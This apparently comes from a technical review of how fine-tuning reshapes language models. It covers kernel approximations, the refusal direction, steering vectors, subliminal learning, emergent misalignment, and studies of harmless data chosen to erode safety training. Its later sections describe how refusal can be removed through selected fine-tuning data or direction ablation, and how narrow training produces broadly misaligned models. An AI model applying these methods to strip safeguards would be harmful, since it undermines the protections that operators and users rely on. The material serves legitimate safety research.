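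Curvature alone can't easily explain these gaps. Removing the strongest penalty on SST-2 let the weights move 8.6 times as far. A purely second-order error would have grown about 74-fold, but the gap grew only 1.6-fold. In this study the linearised model has its own weights, so the gap also includes any difference in how the two models train.

The gaps are also large in absolute terms. The team measured the difference between the two models' predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. On SST-2, the divergence was 0.54 without a penalty and 0.32 with the strongest penalty. If these are averages per review, a divergence of 0.54 is what we would see if the fine-tuned model gave one class a probability of 99% and the linearised model gave it 55%. For 0.32, the probabilities would be 99% and 69%.

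A kernel that doesn't reproduce training runs exactly could still help researchers choose between them. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed the kernel on just 32 examples before training and took its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue after adding a small constant to both. They compared four datasets for each of four choices of which weights to train. For three of the choices, datasets with lower condition numbers always had higher accuracy. For the fourth, one pair of datasets was out of order. But four datasets would fall into the right order by chance one time in 24, and each dataset's accuracy hardly depended on the choice of weights, so the three successes are not independent. On a dataset of business reviews, the four choices gave condition numbers from 39 to 4,167, while accuracy stayed between 88.20% and 88.24%. The team suggests choosing the added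 constant according to which weights are trained.

### Supervised and reinforcement learning in larger models

More recent work tests models 12 to 64 times the size of RoBERTa-base. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it generates its own responses, and an automatic check rewards the correct ones.

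The team took publicly released models and linearised each one around the model its training started from. They then measured the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model's predictions and the linearised model's. The last column gives the share of weights that training left unchanged.

| Starting model | Training | KL divergence | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Supervised, mixed data | 12.73 | 2.8% |
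| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RLVR, maths | 0.06 | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RLVR, code | 0.125 | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Supervised, maths and code | 17.95 | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | RLVR, maths | 0.042 | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | RLVR, maths | 0.052 | 79.3% |

The two Qwen3-8B-Base runs offer the fairest comparison because they share a starting point, and their divergences differ by a factor of more than 400. The share of weights changed doesn't explain this difference. Supervised training changed a smaller share of the weights in Qwen3-8B-Base than either RLVR run changed in the distilled model, but it produced a far larger divergence.

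The linear prediction fails completely for the supervised models. These models choose among roughly 150,000 tokens, so if the divergence is per token, as the paper's formula implies, a model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of at most 11.9. The linearised models therefore did worse than uniform guessing. The starting models would very likely have come closer, because they were already competent language models.

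The low divergences under RLVR are harder to interpret because Nguyen and colleagues don't list the divergence between each fine-tuned model and its starting model. If training barely changed a model's predictions, a prediction of no change would also have a low divergence, so we can't tell from their table how much of the change the linearisation captured. They also report that the linearisation's probabilities for individual tokens correlated closely with those of the RLVR models, but hardly at all with those of the supervised models.

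They also computed the kernel on 256 examples in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using gradients from the MLP layers, and measured its relative change as Malladi's team had. The changes clustered tightly around zero after RLVR but were larger and much more spread out after supervised fine-tuning. They show these results only as a histogram and ran each experiment once because of the cost, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

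Reinforcement learning does not guarantee kernel behaviour either. When the team trained the same 3-billion-parameter model only on hard maths problems and extended the run from 512 to 2,048 steps, the linear approximation began to break down. The model learned to solve more of the problems it could not solve before training, but it forgot how to solve some easier ones. This fits the idea that a fixed kernel favours what a model can already nearly do, and that the model's gradients must change for it to learn something less familiar.

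Nguyen and colleagues had also expected supervised fine-tuning to be close to the kernel regime, partly because of the RoBERTa results. But Malladi's main runs used at most a few hundred examples to adjust the model's choice between a few words, whereas the supervised models in the table had learned to write long chains of reasoning. The results are compatible if how much the training changes the model matters more than whether the training is supervised.

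### Changes in size and changes in direction

In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite for supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B with LoRA to judge the sentiment of financial texts. The kernel changed during training, but its cosine similarity with the initial kernel stayed above 0.99.

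Cosine similarity ignores a kernel's size. Tripling every entry gives a similarity of exactly 1, although the average relative change is 2.0, the limit in Malladi's test. Ignoring size is sensible for some purposes, because a kernel that grows uniformly has the same effect as a higher learning rate, and training follows the same path faster. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this result in which the kernel's direction can also vary slightly.

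However, even at a cosine similarity of 0.99, their theorem allows the part of the training dynamics that the initial kernel misses to be as large as about 14% of the upper limit on the part it captures. Cosine similarity can also hide changes in how prompts affect each other. Suppose two prompts each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves, and the value between them rises from 0.1 to 0.2. A training step on one prompt now has twice as much effect on the other, but the cosine similarity between the old and new kernels is still 0.995.

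The findings don't have to conflict, because a kernel that mostly grows would produce both a high cosine similarity and a large relative change. LoRA training on one narrow task may also change a model less than the supervised runs that Nguyen and colleagues studied. Uniform growth explains their KL divergences of 12.73 and 17.95 less convincingly, since a linearised model that only underestimated the change shouldn't do worse than uniform guessing. To settle the question, researchers would need to measure the kernel's size and direction in the same run.

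Wang and colleagues also used the initial kernel to select 9,000 general training examples that should help alongside 1,000 from a specialised field such as medicine or law. Adding the general examples improved Llama's average score by 8.7 points, compared with 0.8 points from the specialised examples alone. This selection method beat others, but randomly chosen general examples also helped. Choosing useful examples also requires only a rough ranking, so this doesn't show that the kernel could predict the scores themselves.

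### Preference training

In preference training, another name for preference optimisation, each prompt comes with a preferred reply and a rejected one. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2025), Ren and Sutherland adapted the one-step kernel formula to both supervised and preference training. A language model outputs a whole vector of logits, so their formula has three factors:

Δ log pᵢ ≈ −η·Aᵢ·K(i, j)·Gⱼ.

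Gⱼ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits on training prompt j, so it describes which tokens the loss pushes up or down. The kernel K(i, j), now a matrix, converts that push into changes in the logits on another prompt i, and the matrix Aᵢ converts those changes into changes in log-probability. Like the simpler formula, this one doesn't require a constant kernel.

In supervised training, the loss raises the logit of the correct token and lowers the others in proportion to their probability. In preference training, the loss also pushes the rejected reply down. If the rejected reply has probability p, its logit falls in proportion to 1 − p, while each other reply's logit rises in proportion to its own probability, so the most likely of these rises the most.

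Suppose a model has three possible replies to a harmful request, and developers mark a curt refusal as the rejected one. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each reply is a single token and that training changes the logits directly, in one step with a learning rate of 1 that includes only the downward push on the rejected reply.

| Reply | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
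|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the request | 90% | +0.90 | 95.6% |
| Polite refusal | 9% | +0.09 | 4.3% |
| Curt refusal (rejected) | 1% | −0.99 | 0.2% |

The polite refusal's probability falls by more than half, although the loss function includes only the curt one. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and use it to explain why preference training can make even the preferred reply less likely. In practice, the upward push on the preferred reply works against the squeezing, and the kernel determines how much of the upward and downward pushes carries over to other prompts.

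Much of this effect comes from the softmax, so it would occur even if the logits were exactly linear in the weights. A fall in the probability of refusal during preference training is therefore not evidence that the model has left the kernel regime.

### No direct test on refusal

The four studies that tested for kernel behaviour covered sentiment, entailment, maths, code and specialised knowledge, but not refusal, so their results can only suggest by analogy what to expect from safety training. Making an existing refusal slightly more reliable resembles the RoBERTa tasks that needed only a small correction. Supervised training on a large set of long, carefully worded refusals may be closer to the runs for which linearisation failed.

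Reinforcement learning that rewards appropriate refusals could stay close to linear, as RLVR did on maths. But a model that almost never refuses some kind of request would rarely earn the reward at first, like a model given maths problems it almost never solves. Teaching it to refuse might take a long training run that moves it out of the kernel regime.

To test whether fine-tuning stays in the kernel regime, researchers could fine-tune a model on refusals and record the refusal log-odds before and after on held-out harmful and harmless prompts. They would not need to compute a full kernel. For each prompt, the linear prediction of the change in log-odds is the derivative at the starting weights, taken along the whole weight change. Comparing its error with the error from predicting no change would show how much of the change in refusal the linearisation captures. Repeating the comparison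 at several points during training would show when the linearisation stops being accurate.

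## How training updates relate to the refusal direction

Researchers find the refusal direction in a model's activations, but training updates the weights. Each activation is a function of the weights in earlier layers, so a first-order expansion of that function predicts which way a training step moves the activation. We can use this to check whether training on refusals moves it along the refusal direction.

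### How one training step moves an activation

For one prompt, let h be the activation at some layer and at the last token position before the reply. Let J be the Jacobian of h with respect to the weights, and let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to h. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is Jᵀg, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηJᵀg, so the activation changes by

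Δh ≈ J(−ηJᵀg) = −ηJJᵀg.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, uses this formula to investigate where refusal directions come from.

JJᵀ is the NTK of a network whose output is h instead of a refusal score, though Labunets does not mention the NTK. Each entry of JJᵀ is the inner product of the parameter gradients of two activation entries. By the same reasoning, a training step on prompt j changes the activation on prompt i by about −ηJᵢJⱼᵀgⱼ. Like the one-step formula for the output, this approximation requires a small step but not a constant kernel.

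The simplest case is a single linear layer, h = Wx. JJᵀ only multiplies g by ‖x‖², so a training step moves the activation in the direction −g. A step on prompt j moves the activation on another prompt i by −η(xᵢ·xⱼ)gⱼ. The direction is the same, and the distance depends on how similar the layer's inputs are on the two prompts.

In a deeper network, JJᵀ can also change the direction in which the activation moves. Suppose h has two entries, each controlled by its own weight. The first entry changes by 3 per unit change in its weight, and the second by 1. If g = (−1, −1), increasing either entry lowers the loss equally fast, but −JJᵀg = (9, 1), so the activation moves nine times as far along the first entry as along the second. So even if the loss gradient points along the refusal direction, the activation may not move along it.

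In the middle layers, the formula leaves out part of the effect of training. The loss also depends on activations at earlier tokens, through attention in later layers, and Jᵀg does not include this dependence. The formula is exact to first order only at the last layer, where the next-token prediction uses just the final position. Training also changes the weights of later layers, which changes how the model responds to h without moving h itself. A model can therefore learn to refuse more without any movement along the refusal direction at a given layer.

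### Why repeated openings concentrate the gradients

Refusals in safety datasets often begin with the same few words. Labunets looked at the loss on the first token alone. If wₖ is token k's vector in the unembedding matrix, pₖ is its current probability and r is the target token, the gradient at the final vector is

g = Σₖ pₖwₖ − w_r.

Gradient descent pushes the final vector towards the target token's vector and away from the average vector of the tokens the model currently predicts. When every refusal in the dataset begins with "I", the target token's vector is the same for every prompt, so the gradients point in similar directions unless the model's predictions differ greatly between prompts.

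We can measure this concentration with the stable rank. Make a matrix with one row per training example, and put a 1 in the column of the example's first token and zeros everywhere else. With N examples, the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared entries, which is N. The columns are perpendicular, because no example has two first tokens, so the squared spectral norm is the largest column count. This gives Labunets's lemma:

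stable rank = N / (number of examples with the most common first token).

| First tokens of 80 refusals | Most common token | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 80 | 1 |
| 60 the same, 20 others | 60 | 1.33 |
| 16 tokens, equally common | 5 | 16 |

If the 20 other refusals in the second row all begin differently, the matrix has an ordinary rank of 21. Its stable rank is still close to 1 because one column outweighs the rest.

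Gradients can be similar even when the targets vary. Suppose the model would begin every reply with "I", while the 80 targets use m other tokens equally often. Every gradient then includes the same push away from "I". If the unembedding vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the stable rank of the gradients is 2m/(m + 1). This is 1.33 for two tokens and 1.88 for 16, and it stays below 2 for any number of tokens.

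Labunets found a similar plateau in OLMo-2 1B, a chat model from the Allen Institute for AI. Labunets took 80 harmful prompts that the model refuses with a reply beginning "I" and paired them with refusals from pools of 1 to 16 phrases, each with a different first token. As the pool grew, the stable rank of the last-layer gradients soon levelled off. At layer 7, near the middle of this 16-layer model, the stable rank was 1.9 to 2.5 times as high as at the last layer.

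If the layers between layer 7 and the last layer had the same Jacobian on every prompt, a single linear map would convert the last-layer gradients into those at layer 7. Labunets fitted such a map using the 20 strongest directions of the last-layer gradients. Its relative error was 0.594, which leaves about 35% of the gradients' squared size unexplained. The error would probably be larger on new prompts, because Labunets fitted and tested the map on the same 80 prompts. With 20 directions and 80 prompts, a fitted map would explain about 25% of the squared size even if the two sets of gradients were unrelated. One shared Jacobian is therefore a rough approximation here, as we would expect from the differences between prompts that Skifstad and colleagues measured.

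### Comparing the updates with the refusal direction

To measure how training moves activations, Labunets took one small gradient step on a single prompt, recorded the change in the prompt's activation and restored the original weights. Labunets repeated this for 60 prompts from each of seven datasets to get a set of updates to compare with the model's refusal direction. Because these changes are measured directly, they include the effects that the formula leaves out.

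At layer 7, a training step towards a refusing first token moved the average activation along the refusal direction. Steps towards the opening of a compliant reply or a random English word moved it the opposite way. The random-word result suggests that part of this effect arises because the model already gives the refusing token a high probability, so training it on almost any other word makes that token less likely.

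The strongest direction in the layer 7 updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction, ignoring sign. Two random directions in the model's 2,048-dimensional activation space would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so chance cannot explain the match. But a similarity of 0.56 means that the refusal direction accounts for only 31% of the squared length of the strongest update direction.

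Labunets also compared the stable rank of the updates with that of the harmful activations after subtracting the average harmless activation. Both were about 1 to 3, out of a maximum of 60 for 60 prompts. This similarity is weak evidence that the updates explain the refusal direction, because two sets of vectors can have the same stable rank and still point in perpendicular directions. The harmful activations may also have a low stable rank only because their average is far from the harmless average.

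A stricter comparison removes both averages and uses only the remaining variation. At the last layer, this variation matched better for refusing targets than for compliant or random ones in every dataset. At layer 7, the match was weaker and depended more on the dataset than on the target. The evidence specific to refusal is therefore strongest at the last layer, whereas Labunets found that the directions that most influenced refusal came from layers 7 to 10.

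All these steps start from a finished model that already refuses, so they cannot show how the direction arose. Earlier versions of OLMo-2 1B provide some evidence. The base model refused few harmful prompts, and ablating its difference in means had a negligible effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of 60 test prompts, and its direction was closely aligned with the final model's. Later preference training and reinforcement learning roughly preserved this direction, but ablating it had a larger effect than before. The stages differed in data, objective and number of steps, so the comparison does not show which of these produced the direction.

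### Fine-tuning with varied refusals

If repeated openings concentrate refusal in one direction, varied openings should spread it across more directions, and ablating one direction should remove fewer refusals. Labunets tested this by fine-tuning OLMo-2 1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The questions were the same in every run, but the refusals began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, depending on the run. To compare models that refused about equally often, Labunets used the earliest checkpoint from each run at which the model refused at least 60% of the questions.

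With more varied openings, the activations had a higher stable rank and ablation removed fewer refusals. Labunets also tracked the effect of ablation throughout training in the runs with 8 and 16 openings. The largest fall in the refusal rate was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16. In both runs, the effect peaked early and then declined, so the result depends partly on when training stops.

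The chemistry experiment, which kept the questions fixed, is better evidence than an earlier test in which Labunets grouped harmful prompts by the openings of their example refusals. The earlier test also linked more varied wording to a higher stable rank and weaker ablation, but each group contained different prompts, so the subject matter could have varied along with the wording.

The experiment manipulates the wording, not the stable rank. Varied wording could separately raise the stable rank and weaken ablation, in which case the two effects would be correlated without one causing the other. Labunets ablated one direction at a time, so the model's refusals may depend on several directions that would be just as effective if ablated together. Labunets also estimated each direction from the same prompts used to test it.

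The result comes from one small model and a few dozen English prompts. The analysis covers only the first token of each refusal. It also uses isolated steps of plain gradient descent, whereas ordinary training uses large mixed batches and adaptive optimisers. Labunets says that varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence.

### Turning a weight change into a steering vector

The same kind of expansion can approximate the effect of a whole fine-tuning run on an activation. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, start from a LoRA adapter, the set of weight changes that low-rank fine-tuning produces. They multiply the adapter by a strength s, where 0 gives the original model and 1 the fine-tuned one. To first order, the activation on input x is

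h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s·∂h/∂s,

with the derivative taken at s = 0. That derivative is the Jacobian J times the adapter's weight change, so it is a vector in activation space. Adding it to the activation imitates the adapter without changing any weights. With several adapters, the approximation simply adds their vectors.

The derivative differs from prompt to prompt, but ordinary steering uses one vector for all of them. Kunda and colleagues therefore average it over many prompts, which minimises the mean squared difference from the individual derivatives. Their method has two sources of error. The first is curvature in s, which they bound by a constant times s². The second is the averaging, for which they prove

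mean squared error ≤ ½L²Q²,

where L is the largest distance between any two inputs and Q limits how fast the derivative changes with the input.

Both errors appear in a toy activation θ²x. If θ starts at 1 and the adapter adds 0.5, the true change in the activation is 1.25x, while the first-order estimate is x.

| Input x | True change | First-order change | Averaged vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |
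| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

For x = 2, curvature makes the prediction 0.5 too small and averaging adds 1, so steering overshoots the true change by 0.5. For x = 4, both errors make the result too small, so steering produces only 60% of the true change. The mean squared averaging error is 1, within the bound of 2.

Kunda and colleagues tested the method on three writing styles: heavy use of analogies, bullet points, and archaic language. They trained adapters for each style in three models, then used a classifier to check whether the text showed the intended styles, alone and in combination. Steering at one layer with the method produced the intended styles 42.6% of the time on average, compared with 27.4% for the difference in means and 30.3% for the best other method.

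A more direct test of the approximation is how closely the vectors reproduce the adapters' effects. The first two columns of figures below show results for the same adapters, either applied to the weights or converted into one vector per layer.

| Model | Adapters | Vectors at all layers | Vector at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 89.4% | 76.4% | 55.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 76.7% | 32.6% | 40.7% |
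| Gemma 4 E2B | 68.5% | 33.7% | 31.8% |

The approximation works fairly well in Qwen but loses about half the adapters' success in the other two models. In Mistral, steering at all layers did worse than steering at one. The largest failure was on analogies, which Mistral's adapters produced 77.5% of the time and its all-layer vectors produced 0.3% of the time. An analogy has to suit the question, so a single averaged vector may be particularly bad at producing one. The curvature of the layers could also be responsible, and the scores alone are not enough to separate the error due to curvature from the error due to averaging.

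Kunda and colleagues also developed a method of combining adapters that penalises curvature. With it, success at one layer rose by 9.3 percentage points in Qwen, 1.8 in Mistral and 0.2 in Gemma. The method also adds trained correction terms, so the gain may not come from lower curvature. They did not test refusal, and a vector's success at imitating a formatting habit may not carry over to a decision about whether to answer.

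### Fine-tuning that acts like a steering vector

Some fine-tuning seems to work mainly by shifting activations in one direction. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that appears unrelated to the trait. For example, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, have it generate sequences of numbers, and fine-tune a "student" copy of the original model on those numbers. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often.

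In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) compared the average activation shift that the instruction to love cats causes in the teacher with the average shift that fine-tuning causes in the student, measured without any such instruction. The cosine similarity between the two shifts rose steadily during training, but it stayed at about 0.1 for a student trained on ordinary numbers. When the team reset the component of the student's activations along its own shift to the original model's value, over half of the trait-related behaviour disappeared.

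The teacher's shift also helped predict which traits would transfer. For 16 animals, the team added the corresponding vector to the original model and recorded how often the model preferred that animal. In Qwen 2.5 7B, this rate correlated at 0.75 with the student's preference after fine-tuning. Four vectors had no effect, and none of those preferences transferred. The preference for peacocks, whose vector worked well, did not transfer after two passes through the data but did after ten. The vector may therefore be better at predicting what a model can learn than how quickly it will learn.

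These results depend on how the researchers trained the student. The student acquired the trait with Adam but not with plain gradient descent, even though it reached a similarly low loss. Blank and colleagues found that the gradient had a small, consistent component along the teacher's shift, but that a few weights with very large gradients dominated the plain updates. They could not reproduce another team's reported success with carefully tuned gradient descent. The trait also failed to transfer in any of three models when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter.

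The difference between optimisers limits how far we can apply the formula −ηJJᵀg. If Adam keeps only the sign of each weight's gradient, the formula becomes

Δh ≈ −ηJ·sign(Jᵀg).

In the earlier two-weight example, the activation then moves along (3, 1) instead of (9, 1). The plain formula can therefore give the wrong direction for a model trained with Adam, even when the step is small enough for a first-order expansion.

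### Directions for personas and emergent misalignment

Similar questions arise for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated requests. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes two 2025 papers that linked this effect to directions in activation space. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues computed a vector by subtracting a model's activations under a kind system prompt from those under an evil one. They found that narrow fine-tuning shifted models along this vector. Soligo and colleagues extracted difference-in-means directions from models that were already misaligned. Directions from different training sets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, suggesting that the models had converged on a common direction.

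Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a wider range of training data and found that the similarity depends on its format.

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice and odd aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
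| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice and odd aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

They also tested whether a direction from one model controls another. Olmo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Ablating its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. The two directions are almost perpendicular, so on a simple linear account, ablating the second should have had little effect. Doing so may have removed something that restrained the medical model, or may have disrupted the model in some other way.

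Other evidence supports at least some shared structure. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three harmful fine-tunes of one 3-billion-parameter model and found that three of the five attention heads most associated with misalignment were the same in all of them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate features. In four models, harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception and manipulation and weakened some related to safety. Steering along single features could make an aligned model misbehave up to 62% of the time, or return a misaligned one almost to normal.

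A stronger causal test is to intervene during training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removed a small set of persona directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. Broadly misaligned replies fell from 27.7% to zero. The removed directions overlapped with a direction for the model's ordinary assistant behaviour, but excluding that overlap gave the same result. The paper acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish blocking a route to misalignment from improving alignment in general.

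### How well activation shifts predict behaviour

A large shift may not be specific to the trait a researcher wants to predict. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measured the average activation shift in 24 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 8B, each trained on a different trait. About half the length of every shift lay along one shared direction, apparently a general effect of fine-tuning. Two shifts with only this in common would have a cosine similarity of about 0.27. Even models trained on opposite traits did not shift in opposite directions. A positive similarity between a fine-tuning shift and a trait's vector therefore means little without a comparison to unrelated fine-tuning runs, such as those on ordinary numbers in the subliminal learning study.

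A prompt's similarity to the training prompts can help predict whether a fine-tuned model will answer it badly. In a single linear layer, training on one prompt affects the output for another in proportion to the similarity of their inputs. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) proposes a similar rule for whole models, in which misbehaviour spreads to a prompt according to how much its activations overlap with those of the training prompts. Li and colleagues tested a version of this rule on 822 prompts. Before fine-tuning, they measured each prompt's distance from the average training prompt in activation space. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

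The correlation for individual prompts is probably weaker, because the team averaged groups of up to 20 prompts first and reported the best layer. Closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended in three of the four datasets, which may explain part of the effect. Open-endedness did not explain the effect in the fourth dataset, insecure code.

In six tests, the researchers changed a prompt's wording but not its meaning, by paraphrasing it or adding random tokens. Distance had a weak or near-zero correlation with harmfulness in these tests. The misalignment direction's correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.69. A direction that the researchers fitted to the fine-tuned models' harmfulness scores did better, at 0.33 to 0.75. But fitting it requires scores from a model that has already been fine-tuned, so it cannot forecast the effect of a new run.

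A forecast could instead combine a trait's vector v with the gradients of the training data. To first order, training on example j shifts the activation on prompt i along v by −ηv·(JᵢJⱼᵀgⱼ). *Concept Influence* (2026) similarly uses concept vectors and gradients to trace a trait to the training examples that produced it. Predicting behaviour also requires knowing how the activation shift affects it. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that persona scores respond linearly to small activation changes, but this assumption is not evidence that they do. The location of the weight changes also matters. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), unsafe personas generalised less strongly when fine-tuning updated deeper layers.

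*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) found that refusal itself can change without a matching change along the refusal direction. The researchers built a steering edit into a model's weights to suppress refusal, then fine-tuned the model. The model recovered 69% of the lost refusal behaviour, but fine-tuning reversed only about 1% of the edit. The updates affected the edited direction more than random directions, but almost none of that change went towards undoing the edit. Across 20 runs covering several behaviours, the correlation between reversing the edit and recovering the behaviour was 0.23. With so few runs, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6.

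## Where first-order analysis fails to predict the loss of refusal

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can make it stop refusing harmful requests. As *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts, Qi and colleagues showed this with widely used instruction datasets such as Alpaca. First-order analysis offers a test of when it should happen. Let f be the refusal log-odds on a harmful prompt, and let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, with both gradients taken at the starting weights. After training for a short time t, meaning the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate,

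Δf ≈ −t(∇f·g).

If g is orthogonal (perpendicular) to ∇f for every harmful prompt, refusal should survive.

A fine-tuning gradient seems likely to start nearly perpendicular to the weight directions that refusal depends on, because a model has so many weights. A random direction among n weights has on average d/n of its squared length in any fixed set of d perpendicular directions. If refusal depended on 1,000 directions in a model with 7 billion weights, a random update would have on average about one seven-millionth of its squared length in those directions. But fine-tuning gradients are not random, and a gradient that starts perpendicular may not stay perpendicular during training.

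### Ranking harmless data by its gradient

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used the first-order formula to predict which harmless examples weaken refusal. A training step on example z should lower the loss on a compliant answer to a harmful request by η(g_z·g_harm), where g_harm is the gradient for that answer. They averaged g_harm over ten harmful examples and used the average to rank the examples in two instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 examples from the top or bottom of the ranking and had GPT-3.5 judge its replies to 520 harmful requests.

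This one-sided score failed, as the table below shows. On Dolly, the lowest-ranked examples did far more damage than the highest-ranked ones. The team then added the gradient for refusing the same requests, g_safe, and ranked examples by

g_z·g_harm − g_z·g_safe.

| 100 examples used for fine-tuning | Harmful requests answered, Alpaca | Harmful requests answered, Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
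| Highest one-sided score | 46.6% | 4.9% |
| Lowest one-sided score | 53.1% | 47.9% |
| Highest two-sided score | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Lowest two-sided score | 3.8% | 17.5% |

The first term predicts the rise in the log-probability of complying and the second predicts the rise in the log-probability of refusing, so their difference predicts the change in the log-odds. This is a simpler reason to include the second term than the one He et al. suggest, which is that it deals with confounding factors. Suppose a training step on an example lowers the log-probability of complying by 0.2 and that of refusing by 1. The first term alone implies that the example is protective, although the log-odds have shifted by 0.8 towards compliance.

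The two-sided score, computed before training, usefully ranked the outcomes about 25 updates later. However, the lowest-ranked Dolly examples did more damage than random ones, although results varied widely between runs. The team also rescaled the gradients to equal length, so the scores do not predict the size of the change. Selection did not require gradients, since choosing examples whose activations resembled those of harmful examples gave 71.0% on Alpaca and 31.8% on Dolly. This activation method produced the result above 70% that *Follow the Gradient* attributes to gradient selection.

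Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, fine-tuned two newer models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 1.7B, on the selected Alpaca examples and rated their replies to harmful requests from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. When they trained all the weights, Llama's average was 3.70, compared with 1.76 for random Alpaca examples, and Qwen's was 3.68, compared with 2.92. With LoRA, Llama's average was slightly lower after training on the selected examples (1.18) than on random ones (1.31).

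In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and two versions of it with extra safety training. After fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples least similar to harmful data, the models complied with 53–55% of harmful requests, compared with 63–83% after fine-tuning on random examples. Guan and colleagues' selection method gave 62–71% and did worse than random selection in one version. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict between gradients makes the damage worse but is not necessary for it.

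However, their first method compares each example only with harmful data, so it resembles the one-sided score that had already failed. They did not test the two-sided score, whose lowest-ranked Alpaca examples had left Llama 2 answering just 3.8% of harmful requests. Not all later filters rely on gradients. *DataShield* (2026) groups existing methods by whether they use losses, gradients or activations.

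### The alignment instability condition

Springer and colleagues propose that fine-tuning can damage safety even when its gradient is perpendicular to every sensitive direction at the start. They measure safety by the average log-probability of ideal replies, and assume that the model's replies match the ideal distribution before fine-tuning. The loss of safety is then the KL divergence from the original model. It is zero at the starting weights and cannot be negative, so it has no first-order term. For a small weight change Δθ,

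safety loss ≈ ½ΔθᵀFΔθ.

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply a model's output probabilities respond to changes in its weights. For one prompt with only two possible replies, refusing with probability p and complying, it is

F = p(1 − p)∇f∇fᵀ.

In this case ∇f is the only sensitive direction. Over many prompts, the sensitive directions are the eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues.

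The paper's alignment instability condition has three parts:

- Low-rank sensitivity: a few directions account for almost all of F.
- Initial orthogonality: the fine-tuning gradient has a component of at most ε, a small number, in those directions.
- Curvature coupling: as training moves the weights, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions at a rate of at least γ, after weighting each direction by the square root of its eigenvalue.

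### Deriving the fourth-power law

Let A be the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. After a short time t, the weights have moved by about −tg, so the gradient has changed from g to g − tAg. Gradient descent moves the weights against this new gradient, at a velocity of −g + tAg. Adding up the velocity from the start to time t gives

Δθ ≈ −tg + ½t²Ag.

If the initial gradient is exactly perpendicular to the sensitive directions, only the second term moves the weights along them. The weighted displacement is then at least about ½γt². The safety loss is half the square of this displacement:

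safety loss ≥ ½(½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8, approximately.

Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the displacement by 4 and this estimate of the loss by 16. If the gradient overlapped with the sensitive directions from the start, the displacement would grow in proportion to t and the loss in proportion to t², so doubling the time would multiply the loss by only 4.

### How long the law can hold

Springer and colleagues state the law as a lower bound that holds from the start of training up to some time t₀, but their proof does not establish this. The approximation to the safety loss leaves a remainder of up to Ct³ for some constant C, which outweighs any t⁴ term when t is small enough. With γ = 1 and C = 0.01, for example, the bound is negative until t = 0.08. Any initial overlap ε also adds a displacement proportional to t, which outweighs the t² term early on. The proof therefore supports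 the law only in an intermediate period, late enough for the fourth-power term to dominate but early enough for the expansions to be accurate, and it does not guarantee that such a period exists.

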